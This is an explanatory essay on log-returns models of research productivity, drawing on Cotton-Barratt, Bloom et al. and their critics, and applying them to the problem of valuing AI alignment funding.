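# Measured research returns and the missing measure of progress in AI alignment

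## What is a log-returns model of research, and where do its numbers come from?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations where they never tested it. AI companies, governments and charitable funders pay for research on it, and each has to decide how much to spend. Money and researchers are scarce across AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, so trade-offs between projects are unavoidable, as the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* notes. A funder would like to know how much one more researcher, or one more million dollars, adds to what the field would have achieved anyway. The average value of past research is a poor guide to that, because researchers tend to get the easy results first.

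People often answer with a log-returns model, in which each doubling of total research effort adds the same amount of progress, or the same chance of success. Write R for cumulative effort, meaning all the research done on a problem so far, in researcher-years or money, and B for the benefit. Then

B = k ln(R) + c

where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c fixes the starting point and drops out of any comparison between two levels of effort. Doubling R adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whatever R was beforehand, and that amount is the slope. One extra unit of effort adds roughly k/R, so its value halves each time the field doubles.

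Suppose a field has 1,000 researcher-years behind it and a slope of 10 units of progress per doubling, which makes k about 14.4. Another 100 researcher-years add 14.4 × ln(1.1), or about 1.4 units. In a field with the same slope and 10,000 researcher-years behind it, the same 100 add about 0.14. The tenfold ratio follows from assuming this curve and the same slope for both fields, whatever the value of k. The figure of 1.4 does depend on k, and the hard part is setting k from data, which is called calibration.

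Many people use this model without writing it down. The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours have compared causes by how important a problem is, how tractable it is, and how few resources it already gets. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that if importance and tractability stay constant while spending grows, progress must rise with the logarithm of total resources, R. This is because the marginal value in that framework is a constant divided by R, and the sum of such terms is a logarithm.

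Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gathered a series of essays that work the idea out explicitly in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014). The essays contain two models that both give logarithmic returns, one for a whole field and one for a single problem, but the two models' numbers come from very different methods.

### A field with many problems

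In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt considers an area with many separate problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

A toy example shows why progress can grow with the logarithm of effort. Suppose ten problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 each, and ten take 100 each, and every problem is worth one unit of progress. Researchers who start with the easiest have ten units after 10 researcher-years, twenty after 110, and thirty after 1,110. Each batch of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before.

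Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extremes. If researchers knew every cost and benefit and tackled the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost first, returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a central range. If they knew nothing and worked on every problem in parallel, returns would fall somewhat more slowly. He tested the second case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, a logarithm would halve the rate of return, but in the spreadsheet it fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, spread over more orders of magnitude, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspects the gap is mostly an artefact, because it arises from effort concentrating on fewer remaining problems, whereas real fields usually open up new questions as they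 grow.

The approximation is weakest at the start and end of a field. Returns may be better than logarithmic early on and worse near the end, when few problems remain. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) compared manpower with the number of first-rate contributors in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. A logarithm held up except in the early phases, where a square root seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, going from 100 to 200 researchers adds 4.1 units and going from 200 to 400 adds 5.9, so each doubling adds more than the last instead of the same amount. This matters when applying the model to a young field, although, as Cotton-Barratt observes, it is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress.

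### Reading the slope off a field's history

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had derived the same law from the history of science in *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns*, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. If resources grow from a starting level R₀ at a rate g, they reach R after a time ln(R/R₀)/g. If discoveries arrive at a steady rate of a per year, their total over that time is (a/g) ln(R/R₀), which is the log-returns equation with k = a/g.

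Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, explains the pattern by the limits of instruments. Once scientists exhaust the major findings that one generation of telescopes or particle accelerators can reach, further findings require a more expensive generation. Cotton-Barratt thinks this explanation covers only a fairly restricted set of fields, and his own theory doesn't rely on it. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern, roughly constant progress alongside exponentially growing research effort, in most of the fields they could measure, according to Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018).

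One weakness of Rescher's inference is that both of his series simply move with time. A quantity that grows linearly is logarithmic in one that grows exponentially, whatever connects the two, so he would have found the same k even if discoveries had come at a steady pace for reasons unrelated to budgets. The count also depends on the standard for "first-rate". Wagner-Döbler's data support Rescher's view that returns grow more slowly at higher quality levels, so a historian with a lower standard would see a faster-growing field. Wagner-Döbler also found that the ratio of first-rate contributors to the logarithm of manpower fluctuated a good deal over time instead of holding steady.

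Still, k = a/g is a usable recipe: divide yearly progress by the growth rate of resources. Cotton-Barratt applies it to medicine. Suppose that investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and that the research adds about six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. Six months a decade is 0.6 months a year, so each 3% increase in total resources buys about 0.6 months. At 3% a year resources double in a little over 23 years, which puts the slope at about 14 months of healthy life per doubling. (The 3% is growth in yearly spending, while R is cumulative. After a long run of steady growth the two rise at the same rate, so the substitution does no harm here. It would do harm in a field whose funding had only just taken off.)

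The six-month figure is less certain than it looks. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) gives a fuller version of the calculation, using Cotton-Barratt's guesses where it had no source. Measured life expectancy had risen by two years per decade, but sanitation, income and much else contribute to that rise, and research also improves the quality of life. So Cotton-Barratt guessed that medicine contributed between 0.15 and 1.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health) per person per decade, with a median of 0.5. He put the growth of investment between 2% and 5%, with a median of 3%. The medians give the same 14 months as before. Combining the extremes gives a slope that could lie anywhere from about 0.2 to about 5 QALYs per doubling, a factor of roughly 25.

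To estimate a donation's value from the slope, we have to consider what would have happened without it, a comparison that Cotton-Barratt treats as central. Somebody would probably have found most of the results later, so extra money mainly brings progress forward. Under log returns with 3% growth, the advantage from an extra dollar fades by 3% a year, so the total benefit is about 33 times the first year's. Giving What We Can estimated that first-year benefit at around 2 million QALYs for about $600 billion of yearly resources, which led to a figure of about $8,500 per QALY, with a rough 90% interval from $2,000 to $36,000. According to the same post, Britain's National Health Service would typically pay up to around $50,000 per QALY. Even the top of the interval is below that, so the calculation supports spending more on medical research despite the uncertain slope and other guesswork.

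It works because medicine has an outcome that people can count and value. Nobody disputes that those two years per decade were gained, though someone could disagree with Cotton-Barratt about how much of the gain came from research.

### A single problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's other model, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, needs no historical data. It covers one-off problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to an order of magnitude, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty threshold D, and that researchers solve it completely once their cumulative effort reaches D, and not at all before then.

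Nobody knows D, so the model describes beliefs about it. Cotton-Barratt has in mind cases where no tenfold range of difficulty, from X to 10X, deserves more than about a 30% probability. In such cases, he argues, a person's beliefs will be fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, and one can approximate them as flat between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is then the share of the range already covered:

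P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

This again has the form B = k ln(R) + c, with a probability in place of B and k = 1/ln(y/x). An extra unit of effort at z raises that probability by about 1/(z ln(y/x)).

Suppose someone thinks the problem could take anything from 100 researcher-years to 1 million. That range covers four factors of ten, so each one carries a 25% chance. The chance of success is 25% by 1,000 researcher-years and 50% by 10,000, and each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. A colleague agrees about the lower end but thinks the problem could take up to 100 million. For her, each doubling adds only 5 points, and the chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years is 17%. The slope depends only on y/x, the ratio of the upper end to the lower end, and both people chose that ratio by judgement.

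Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this model is crude. In his illustration, the flat approximation is off by up to about a factor of 2 over the central range. It can fail badly when part of the work is predictable. If a task includes a known chore that takes 1,000 units of effort, the task can't be finished with less, and the chance of success may climb steeply just past that point. The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution, since the probability reaches 1 at y. It describes beliefs before work begins. Revising them after unsuccessful effort is a further step, which depends on being able to recognise success.

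The two models are easy to confuse because their curves look alike. In the field model, a doubling of effort produces results that people can count, but in the single-problem model it may produce nothing. There, the benefit is zero until effort reaches D, when all of it arrives at once, and the smooth curve shows only someone's uncertainty about D. A funder would therefore be wrong to read "7.5 points per doubling" as a steady stream of partial solutions.

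### Which of the two applies to alignment?

If alignment consists of many separate problems of similar value, the field model fits, and in principle someone could calibrate it from history, as Cotton-Barratt did for medicine. If most of the benefit depends on one central advance, the field model's assumptions fail. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model, or perhaps a hybrid.

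Cotton-Barratt himself applied the single-problem version to AI in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He asked whether safety researchers should prepare for human-level AI arriving within 20 years or in 20 to 70 years. He assumed that the chance of success is very roughly linear in the logarithm of resources, so the value of extra work falls as 1/x, where x is now all the work the problem will receive before people need a solution. The problem would receive less total work if AI arrived early, so an extra unit of work is worth more in that case.

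Cotton-Barratt collected estimates for the inputs from researchers at his institute. Their median estimates were that the early case is 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present-day work is 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later case would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplied together, these figures imply that extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. But the five estimates of the last figure ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would put the value of extra work on the early case anywhere from about half to about ten times that of extra work on the later one. He said that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

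His calculation doesn't use a value for the slope, k, because he compares two versions of the AI safety problem that have the same k in the simplified model, so it cancels. It doesn't cancel for a funder choosing between alignment and medical research, or for a company deciding how many of its researchers to move onto alignment, so they need to know how much progress each doubling of effort produces.

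To calculate k = a/g for alignment, we can at least estimate g, the growth of resources, by counting researchers and adding up budgets. Medicine had life expectancy as a measure of a, the yearly progress, but nobody has a comparable series for alignment. It isn't obvious what such a series would count, or whether researchers could tell at the time that it had gone up.

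## How were research returns measured for transistors, crops and medicine?

In a handful of fields, economists have a yearly measure of progress that they can compare with research spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) is the best-known study to use such measures. It tested an assumption in many theories of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology improving by the same percentage every year. The paper wasn't meant to help funders choose between causes, but it estimated how quickly research gets harder as a field advances, and funders can use that estimate to calculate the slope of a log-returns model.

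The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps most fully. Its chip and crop results are the same as in the published version, but its figures for the US economy as a whole and for two of the cancer measures are different.

### Growth per effective researcher

The method starts with the choice of an output. Ideally this would be ideas, but nobody knows what the units of an idea are. Bloom and his co-authors therefore define a constant flow of ideas as whatever produces constant percentage growth in an output such as transistors on a chip or bushels of corn per acre. They admit that this is just a convenient definition, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Corn works well as an output because people measure it much as they did 150 years ago,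 as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out. A yearly count of cars would be more controversial because cars have changed so much.

After choosing an output, they take its yearly growth rate. To measure research effort, they divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker. The result is the "effective number of researchers", the number that the budget could have hired if all of it had gone on salaries. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives an example. Suppose an industry spent $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000. It had 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if half the money went on equipment and materials.

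Research spending needs to be adjusted by a wage because a growing economy pays its scientists more each decade. Raw spending would rise even if a team of constant size kept producing constant growth, and research would wrongly appear to be getting less productive. Spending also has an advantage over a headcount because, if companies hire the best people first, the less able people they hire later earn less and count for less. The economists used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage. That average may cover less talented graduates as more people go to college, so they repeated the calculations with GDP per person instead and got similar results.

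The last step is to divide the growth rate by the effective number of researchers, which gives research productivity. The growth theories in question imply that this stays constant.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously. They added up the R&D of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since they took growth to be constant, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

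That factor depends on which research is counted, because many of these companies also do work unrelated to transistor density. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When the economists scaled each company's R&D by the share of its patents in semiconductors, they found that productivity had fallen by a factor of only 8. A broader count, which included all the R&D of semiconductor specialists, gave a factor of 26. Counting Intel alone gave 347, and Intel plus AMD gave 352. These last two figures are poor guides to the field. The economists estimate that Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the 347-fold change must come from Intel's own growth.

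For crops, the output is yield per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat from 1969 to 2009. A narrow definition of research covers only work on the plants' biological efficiency, such as cross-breeding and genetic engineering. A broad definition adds work on protecting and maintaining crops. Under the narrow definition, research productivity fell by 9.9% a year for corn, 7.3% for soybeans, 6.1% for wheat and 3.4% for cotton. Under the broad definition, it fell by 6.2% a year for corn, 4.4% for soybeans and 3.3% for wheat, but rose by 1.3% a year for cotton. Both calculations use the same cotton yields, so the change of sign comes entirely from what counts as cotton research.

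The economists measured medicine's output in several ways. One was the yearly number of new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that regulators haven't approved before. By this measure, research productivity fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. Another was years of life saved, the gain in life expectancy from falling death rates from a particular disease. For this output, they measured research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on the disease. In the working paper, research productivity for heart disease fell by 3.7% a year using publications and 7.2% using trials. For all cancers together, it fell by 0.6% a year using publications, a rate that halves it in 116 years, and by 5.7% using trials, which halves it in 12 years.

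In two of the cancer categories, research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. The paper suggests that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas, which fits the better-than-logarithmic early phases in Wagner-Döbler's data on mathematics and physics.

Bloom and colleagues say they chose cases where they could best measure both the output of ideas and the inputs. They worried that these cases might be unrepresentative, so they also studied publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, market value or employment as the output. Research productivity fell there too, by about 9% a year on average across their samples, although in one sample of 1,712 companies it rose for 22% of them. This suggests that the decline isn't peculiar to industries like chips and corn. But the samples include only companies that report both R&D and sales,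 so they don't show whether research productivity is falling in fields where output can't be counted.

### Turning β into a slope

To compare fields, the economists fit an equation that lets research get harder as technology improves. Write A for the level of the output, such as transistors per chip, and S for the effective number of researchers in a given year. Then

growth rate of A = α A^(−β) S

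where α is a constant. Research productivity is the αA^(−β) part. Each 1% rise in A lowers it by about β%, so one can estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the output grows. For chips that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Chips have the lowest β of the case studies with a positive one, even though their research productivity fell fairly fast. It fell fast because the industry expanded its research so much, and each percentage point of progress made the next one only a little harder.

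The link to log returns takes a few lines of calculus. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, so the equation rearranges to

A^(β−1) dA = α S dt

Adding up both sides from a starting date, with R for the cumulative effort since then and A₀ for the level of output at the start, gives

A^β = A₀^β + αβR

Once R is large enough for the starting term A₀^β to be negligible, taking logarithms gives

ln A = (1/β) ln R + constant

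This is the log-returns model with ln A as the benefit and k = 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative effort adds (1/β) ln 2 to ln A, and so multiplies A by 2^(1/β).

With β = 0.2, doubling research effort multiplies chip density by 2⁵, or 32. Research effort that grows by 6.8% a year doubles in about ten years, and chip density doubles five times in that period. This is the same calculation as k = a/g in Cotton-Barratt's essays, where a is yearly progress (35%) and g is the yearly growth of resources (6.8%).

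The table gives the values of β that Bloom and colleagues report for chips and crops. The last column follows from the formula.

| Output | Research counted | Yearly change in research productivity | β | A doubling of cumulative effort multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | Semiconductor R&D | −6.8% | 0.2 | 32 |
| Corn yield | Narrow | −9.9% | 7.2 | 1.10 |
| Corn yield | Broad | −6.2% | 4.5 | 1.17 |
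| Soybean yield | Narrow | −7.3% | 6.3 | 1.12 |
| Soybean yield | Broad | −4.4% | 3.8 | 1.20 |
| Wheat yield | Narrow | −6.1% | 6.8 | 1.11 |
| Wheat yield | Broad | −3.3% | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Cotton yield | Narrow | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| Cotton yield | Broad | +1.3% | −0.9 | no fixed factor |

The medical cases have no β, because their outputs aren't percentage growth rates and the value of β would depend on the units. Cotton under the broad definition has a β but no slope, because its β is negative. A^β then shrinks as A grows, so the starting term never becomes negligible and returns aren't logarithmic.

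The slopes differ widely. A doubling of research multiplies chip density by 32 but raises corn yields by only 10%, and on the model's logarithmic scale, the slope for chips is 36 times the slope for corn. Some of that gap comes from what people chose to count, since 10% more corn and 10% more transistors aren't worth the same. But the gap still means there is no typical measured slope that could be applied to another field.

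Even a single field's slope is less certain than it appears in the table. Two industry-wide counts of the same chip research over the same years give different values of β. In one, productivity falls by a factor of 8, which implies a β of 0.14, so doubling effort multiplies density by nearly 160. In the other, it falls by a factor of 26, which implies a β of 0.22 and a multiple of about 24.

The starting term can also matter. Suppose we count chip research from a date when existing knowledge was already worth as much as all the research done since. Doubling the research done since that date then raises the total by only half, so density rises by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, instead of 2⁵, or 32. The same would happen with corn, which farmers had been improving long before 1969.

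The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce in a given year, although some of them will duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues checked an alternative in which research effort enters as S^(3/4), so that doubling the researchers raises the flow of ideas by only about 68%. This changes the size of the decline in research productivity, but productivity still falls. The slope doesn't change if output and research effort both grow at steady rates. In that case, allowing for duplication lowers the estimate of β by a quarter but also makes research effort count for a quarter less, so the two changes cancel and the slope is still the ratio of the two growth rates.

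### Percentages, bushels and years

Most of the criticism is about measuring progress in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that an idea could just as well add a fixed number of transistors to a chip as a fixed percentage. By their calculation, the number of transistors added to a chip each year was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971. The number of researchers grew only 18-fold, so research productivity measured this way would have *risen* about 64,000-fold.

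Clancy illustrates the same disagreement with corn. Between 1980 and 2008 American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1%, so research became less productive when measured by percentage growth, but its productivity stayed roughly constant when measured by bushels added.

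Bloom and his co-authors had conceded most of this in advance with their remark about the title. Their reason for using percentages comes from growth theory, where steady percentage growth in technology is what produces steady percentage growth in income. And their equation can describe either view. If constant effort produces constant absolute gains, β is exactly 1. Below 1, each researcher adds more transistors or bushels as time goes on, and above 1 each adds fewer. Chips have a β of 0.2, so switching to absolute gains does reverse the verdict for them. It doesn't for corn, soybeans or wheat, where β is at least 3.7 under both definitions of research. (Clancy's corn example comes out differently because it uses total agricultural research, which was flat, whereas the research that Bloom and colleagues counted for each crop was growing.)

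The argument over what to call an idea therefore matters less for estimating a slope than it first seems, because β summarises the same history either way. It does matter that the equal steps are in ln A. If a funder instead valued each transistor equally, chip research would have strongly increasing returns, since density rises with the fifth power of cumulative effort.

For medicine, the economists switched from percentage growth to years of life saved, on the grounds that life expectancy usually rises in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that this lets the past pace of progress determine the definition of an idea. If analysts always choose the scale on which progress has been steady, output is constant by construction, and research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises. They also show that the choice changes the result. In their recalculation for 1975 to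 2006, medical research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if life expectancy increases with the logarithm of the number of ideas. They find the second assumption more plausible because the risk of death climbs so steeply with age. The objection is fair, and it also applies to crops in the other direction, because the economists kept percentage growth there even though yields also rose in a straight line.

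Another complaint is that a single output misses other kinds of progress. Chip makers have put a lot of research into energy efficiency, for example, which density doesn't capture. Whole technologies also replace one another, as cars replaced horses, so research on each one could get harder while research in general didn't. Bloom and colleagues respond by looking at broader outputs. Years of life saved should reflect any new kind of treatment, and total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital, should reflect new technology of every kind. They find that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while research productivity for TFP fell about 41-fold. The corresponding β is a little over 3, so doubling research would raise TFP by about a quarter.

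But TFP changes for many reasons besides research. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, but it is hard to believe that Italian technology got worse over that time. The slope for a whole economy therefore deserves less trust than the slope for chips, where people agree on what counts as a transistor.

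### Who did the research, and when?

The measure of research input has problems too. Guzey and colleagues reduce the 18-fold rise in chip research in four steps. Excluding patents outside semiconductors lowers it to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half of the remaining semiconductor research was on products such as solar cells and sensors, the rise drops to 4-fold. If the typical researcher also became a quarter as productive because the most talented people left for software, there was no rise. If older, more bureaucratic companies also make research twice as hard, the effective amount of research halved. Only the first step uses data about the companies, and Guzey and colleagues say a constant number of researchers is implausible. Wages should also reflect part of any decline in talent, since less able people tend to earn less.

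Still, a steep slope is very sensitive to the estimate of how much effective research grew. If effective research rose only 4-fold, β is about 0.09 and doubling effort multiplies chip density by almost 2,000 instead of 32. If it didn't rise at all, β is zero, and each extra researcher-year raises density by the same percentage forever.

Alston and Pardey (2022), both agricultural economists, raise a more basic objection about timing in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* They don't dispute that growth per researcher has fallen, but they do dispute what that ratio means. Bloom and colleagues compare growth with research done at about the same time (for agriculture as a whole, they use growth over the next five years) and assume the research's effects last forever. In practice, a new wheat variety takes years to breed and more years to spread, and it then becomes less effective as pests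 evolve. The standard models of farm research assume that its effect builds up slowly and fades to nothing after 35 or 50 years.

In such models, a constant research budget eventually produces no growth, because all the research goes into replacing what has become obsolete. Growth per researcher can therefore fall even if individual researchers achieve as much as before. Alston and Pardey support this with data on wheat breeding. The number of breeding scientists in the United States has stayed around 200 since 1970, while the number of new varieties that farmers plant each year rose from 20 or 30 in the 1990s to about 70 by the mid-2010s. They also found that the ratio of new varieties to the stock of usable knowledge from past research declined until the early 1990s, was flat until about 2000 and has risen since.

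Wheat yields, however, kept rising in a straight line, so their percentage growth slowed. A new variety that only protects against a fungus counts as a success for the breeder but doesn't raise the yield above last year's. Both sets of economists can be right about wheat because they measure different outputs. Yield is the better output for a funder who wants more wheat per acre, but yield figures don't show the value of maintenance research, which is the harvest that would otherwise have failed.

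The timing problem also affects the log-returns model. In the standard farm model, each doubling of the usable stock of knowledge raises productivity by the same percentage. This gives a curve of the same shape, but the usable stock excludes research that is obsolete or hasn't yet affected productivity, while cumulative effort includes it. If spending has grown at a steady rate for a long time, both quantities grow at the same rate and the slope is the same. If spending levels off, cumulative effort keeps rising after the usable stock stops growing, so a model based on cumulative effort predicts progress that doesn't occur.

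### Newer estimates from company data

Despite these disputes, Clancy finds considerable agreement that, with few exceptions, constant percentage progress has needed more and more research. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly accepted this pattern and asked whether research is really the cause.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked US patents to Census records for all American companies with employees from 1977 onwards. They looked separately at how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a given company, a 10% increase in R&D went with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end. The link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken. But the growth that remained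 after accounting for patents declined across companies in general, especially after 2002.

If Fort and colleagues are right, Bloom and colleagues' method attributes to research a slowdown that has other causes, such as regulation or changes in competition, and β comes out too high. Fort and colleagues add that the equation can always fit the data perfectly, because economists choose a separate β for each field and period. That is a good reason not to assume that the β of 0.2 for chips will hold for the next forty years. However, Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and their estimates aren't causal. They also mention that part of the slowdown could come from companies benefiting less from each other's ideas, which would be a change in the returns to research.

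Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the extra output from an extra dollar of R&D rose sharply. They argue that overall growth was nevertheless slow because R&D now becomes obsolete faster, as rival companies overtake one another's technology. A company's return on research can therefore rise without its industry progressing any faster, because part of the company's gain is taken from its competitors. A funder who cares about a whole field would need to know the industry's return, since the company's could be badly misleading.

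A study of economics suggests that the answer may also depend on how broadly a field is defined. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of new articles grew, peaked and declined, much as expected if researchers use up the easy findings first. But new topics kept replacing old ones, and the growth of the discipline's total output did not slow. The study measures output by publications and citations, so the finding is reliable only to the extent that these track what economists have learned.

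## What must a measure of progress do before it can set the slope?

A measure of progress must meet four requirements before it can set the slope of a log-returns model. People must be able to observe it repeatedly while the level of effort changes. One unit must mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The measure must be separate from the effort that went into the work, and it must track the outcome the funder is paying for. Economics articles, drug approvals and patents are easy to count, but a rising count doesn't necessarily measure progress. Transistor density meets all four requirements fairly well, while most other outputs fail at least one.

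### Failures frequent enough to count

A slope describes how progress changes as effort changes, so a single success isn't enough to measure it. Weather forecasting is close to ideal for measuring one, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they kept checking for decades while their budgets and computers grew. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros, 2012) uses 50 years of weather prediction and 170 years of rising life expectancy to argue that the measurable results of science grow much more slowly than the resources going into it.

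Aviation shows that people can measure safety, even though it looks harder to measure because success consists of accidents that don't happen. Investigators record crashes and airlines record flights. Dividing crashes by flights gives an accident rate, which has fallen enormously since the early years of jet travel.

This works only because there are so many flights. Suppose airlines make 30 million flights a year and have one accident per million flights. They should expect about 30 accidents a year, give or take five or six by chance. If safety research halved the rate, the count would drop to about 15, and analysts would notice within a year or two. With only 100,000 flights a year, halving the rate would reduce accidents from one every 10 years to one every 20, and analysts might need centuries of data to be sure the rate had changed. They could estimate a slope from the same safety improvement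 only when there were many flights.

An accident rate also needs a matching record of effort. Aircraft became safer through better engines, radar, pilot training and regulation, so the record would have to include the research behind each of these. Economists faced the same problem with the price of artificial light, which has a long historical record. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes Bloom and colleagues' reason for leaving light out of their study: generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and "we simply did not know how to construct a research series" that covered them all.

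In a young field, the slope can depend heavily on whose effort is counted. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could count only the people working on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. When a field is new, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base. Suppose a field gains 12 points of progress in six years, while the narrow count doubles three times and the broad count doubles once. The slope is then 4 points per doubling on the narrow count and 12 on the broad one.

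Even long records of progress and effort may contain little information if the two rise together. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the American data on total factor productivity (TFP) that Bloom and his co-authors had used, which had 67 yearly observations from 1948 to 2014. The correlation between productivity and research effort was 0.974, which left the equivalent of only about three observations for distinguishing how much a year's research contributes from how quickly ideas get harder to find.

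They couldn't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that research had no effect on productivity. If we assume that research helps, their estimate of k is about 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06, so a doubling of research raises TFP by roughly 19%. That is close to the earlier estimate. But these data only weakly support the assumption that research helps, so it has to rest mostly on something else. Economists would learn more about the slope from a government halving a field's budget for ten years and then restoring it than from several decades of smooth growth.

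### One series on three scales

The next difficulty is the choice of scale, which Cotton-Barratt inadvertently illustrates in his discussion of experience curves. For many products, each doubling of production lowers the unit cost by a roughly fixed percentage. He explains this by assuming that manufacturers learn as they produce, that the number of breakthroughs grows with the logarithm of production, and that each breakthrough multiplies the cost by the same factor.

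Suppose each doubling of cumulative production brings one breakthrough, and each breakthrough cuts the cost by 20%:

| Cumulative production (thousands) | Breakthroughs | Cost per unit | Units that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1 | $80.00 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 2 | $64.00 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 3 | $51.20 | 19.5 |
| 16 | 4 | $40.96 | 24.4 |

For the same factory, returns are exactly logarithmic if we count breakthroughs, since every doubling adds one. They are worse than logarithmic if we count dollars saved per unit, since successive doublings save $20, $16, $12.80 and $10.24. They are better than logarithmic if we count how many units $1,000 buys, since successive doublings add 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9 units.

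The general rule is short. If ln A = k ln R + c, then

A = e^c R^k

so a series that is logarithmic when we record ln A is a power law when we record A itself. In the table, the units that $1,000 buys rise with cumulative production to the power of 0.32.

The scale should depend on what the person making the decision wants. A buyer who needs a fixed number of units should look at the dollars saved, and a buyer with a fixed budget should look at how many units it buys. Researchers often choose the scale differently. Erdil and colleagues suggest picking whichever of X, log X or exp X should eventually grow exponentially when research does. That is sensible for fitting the equation that Bloom and his co-authors use, but choosing a scale because past progress was steady on it is open to the objection that Guzey and colleagues raised about life expectancy. *Should-Read*, a short comment on the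 same research from the American think tank Equitable Growth, similarly asks of the percentage scale, "why should that be the benchmark?"

Chess has an unusually good unit in Elo, the standard rating system. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, whether the two are beginners or champions. Erdil and colleagues convert ratings of the chess program Stockfish into computing efficiency, meaning how much less computation it needs to play equally well. On their conversion, 100 points correspond to about a doubling of efficiency. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in efficiency, and log returns in Elo are a power law in efficiency. A consistent unit still doesn't settle how useful a gain is. For example, a program that improves from 3,500 to 3,600 is no more useful to someone who wants a sparring partner for club players.

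Bloom and colleagues report no β for medicine because of the same problem. β depends on the percentage growth of the output, and a percentage depends on where we start counting. American life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. From a level of 75 years, that is growth of 0.24% a year. If medical research grew by 4% a year and caused all of the gain, β would be about 17. Someone who cared only about years of life beyond 50 might subtract 50 from every life expectancy figure. The gain would still be 1.8 years per decade, but from a level of 25 years that is growth of 0.72% a year, and β would be under 6.

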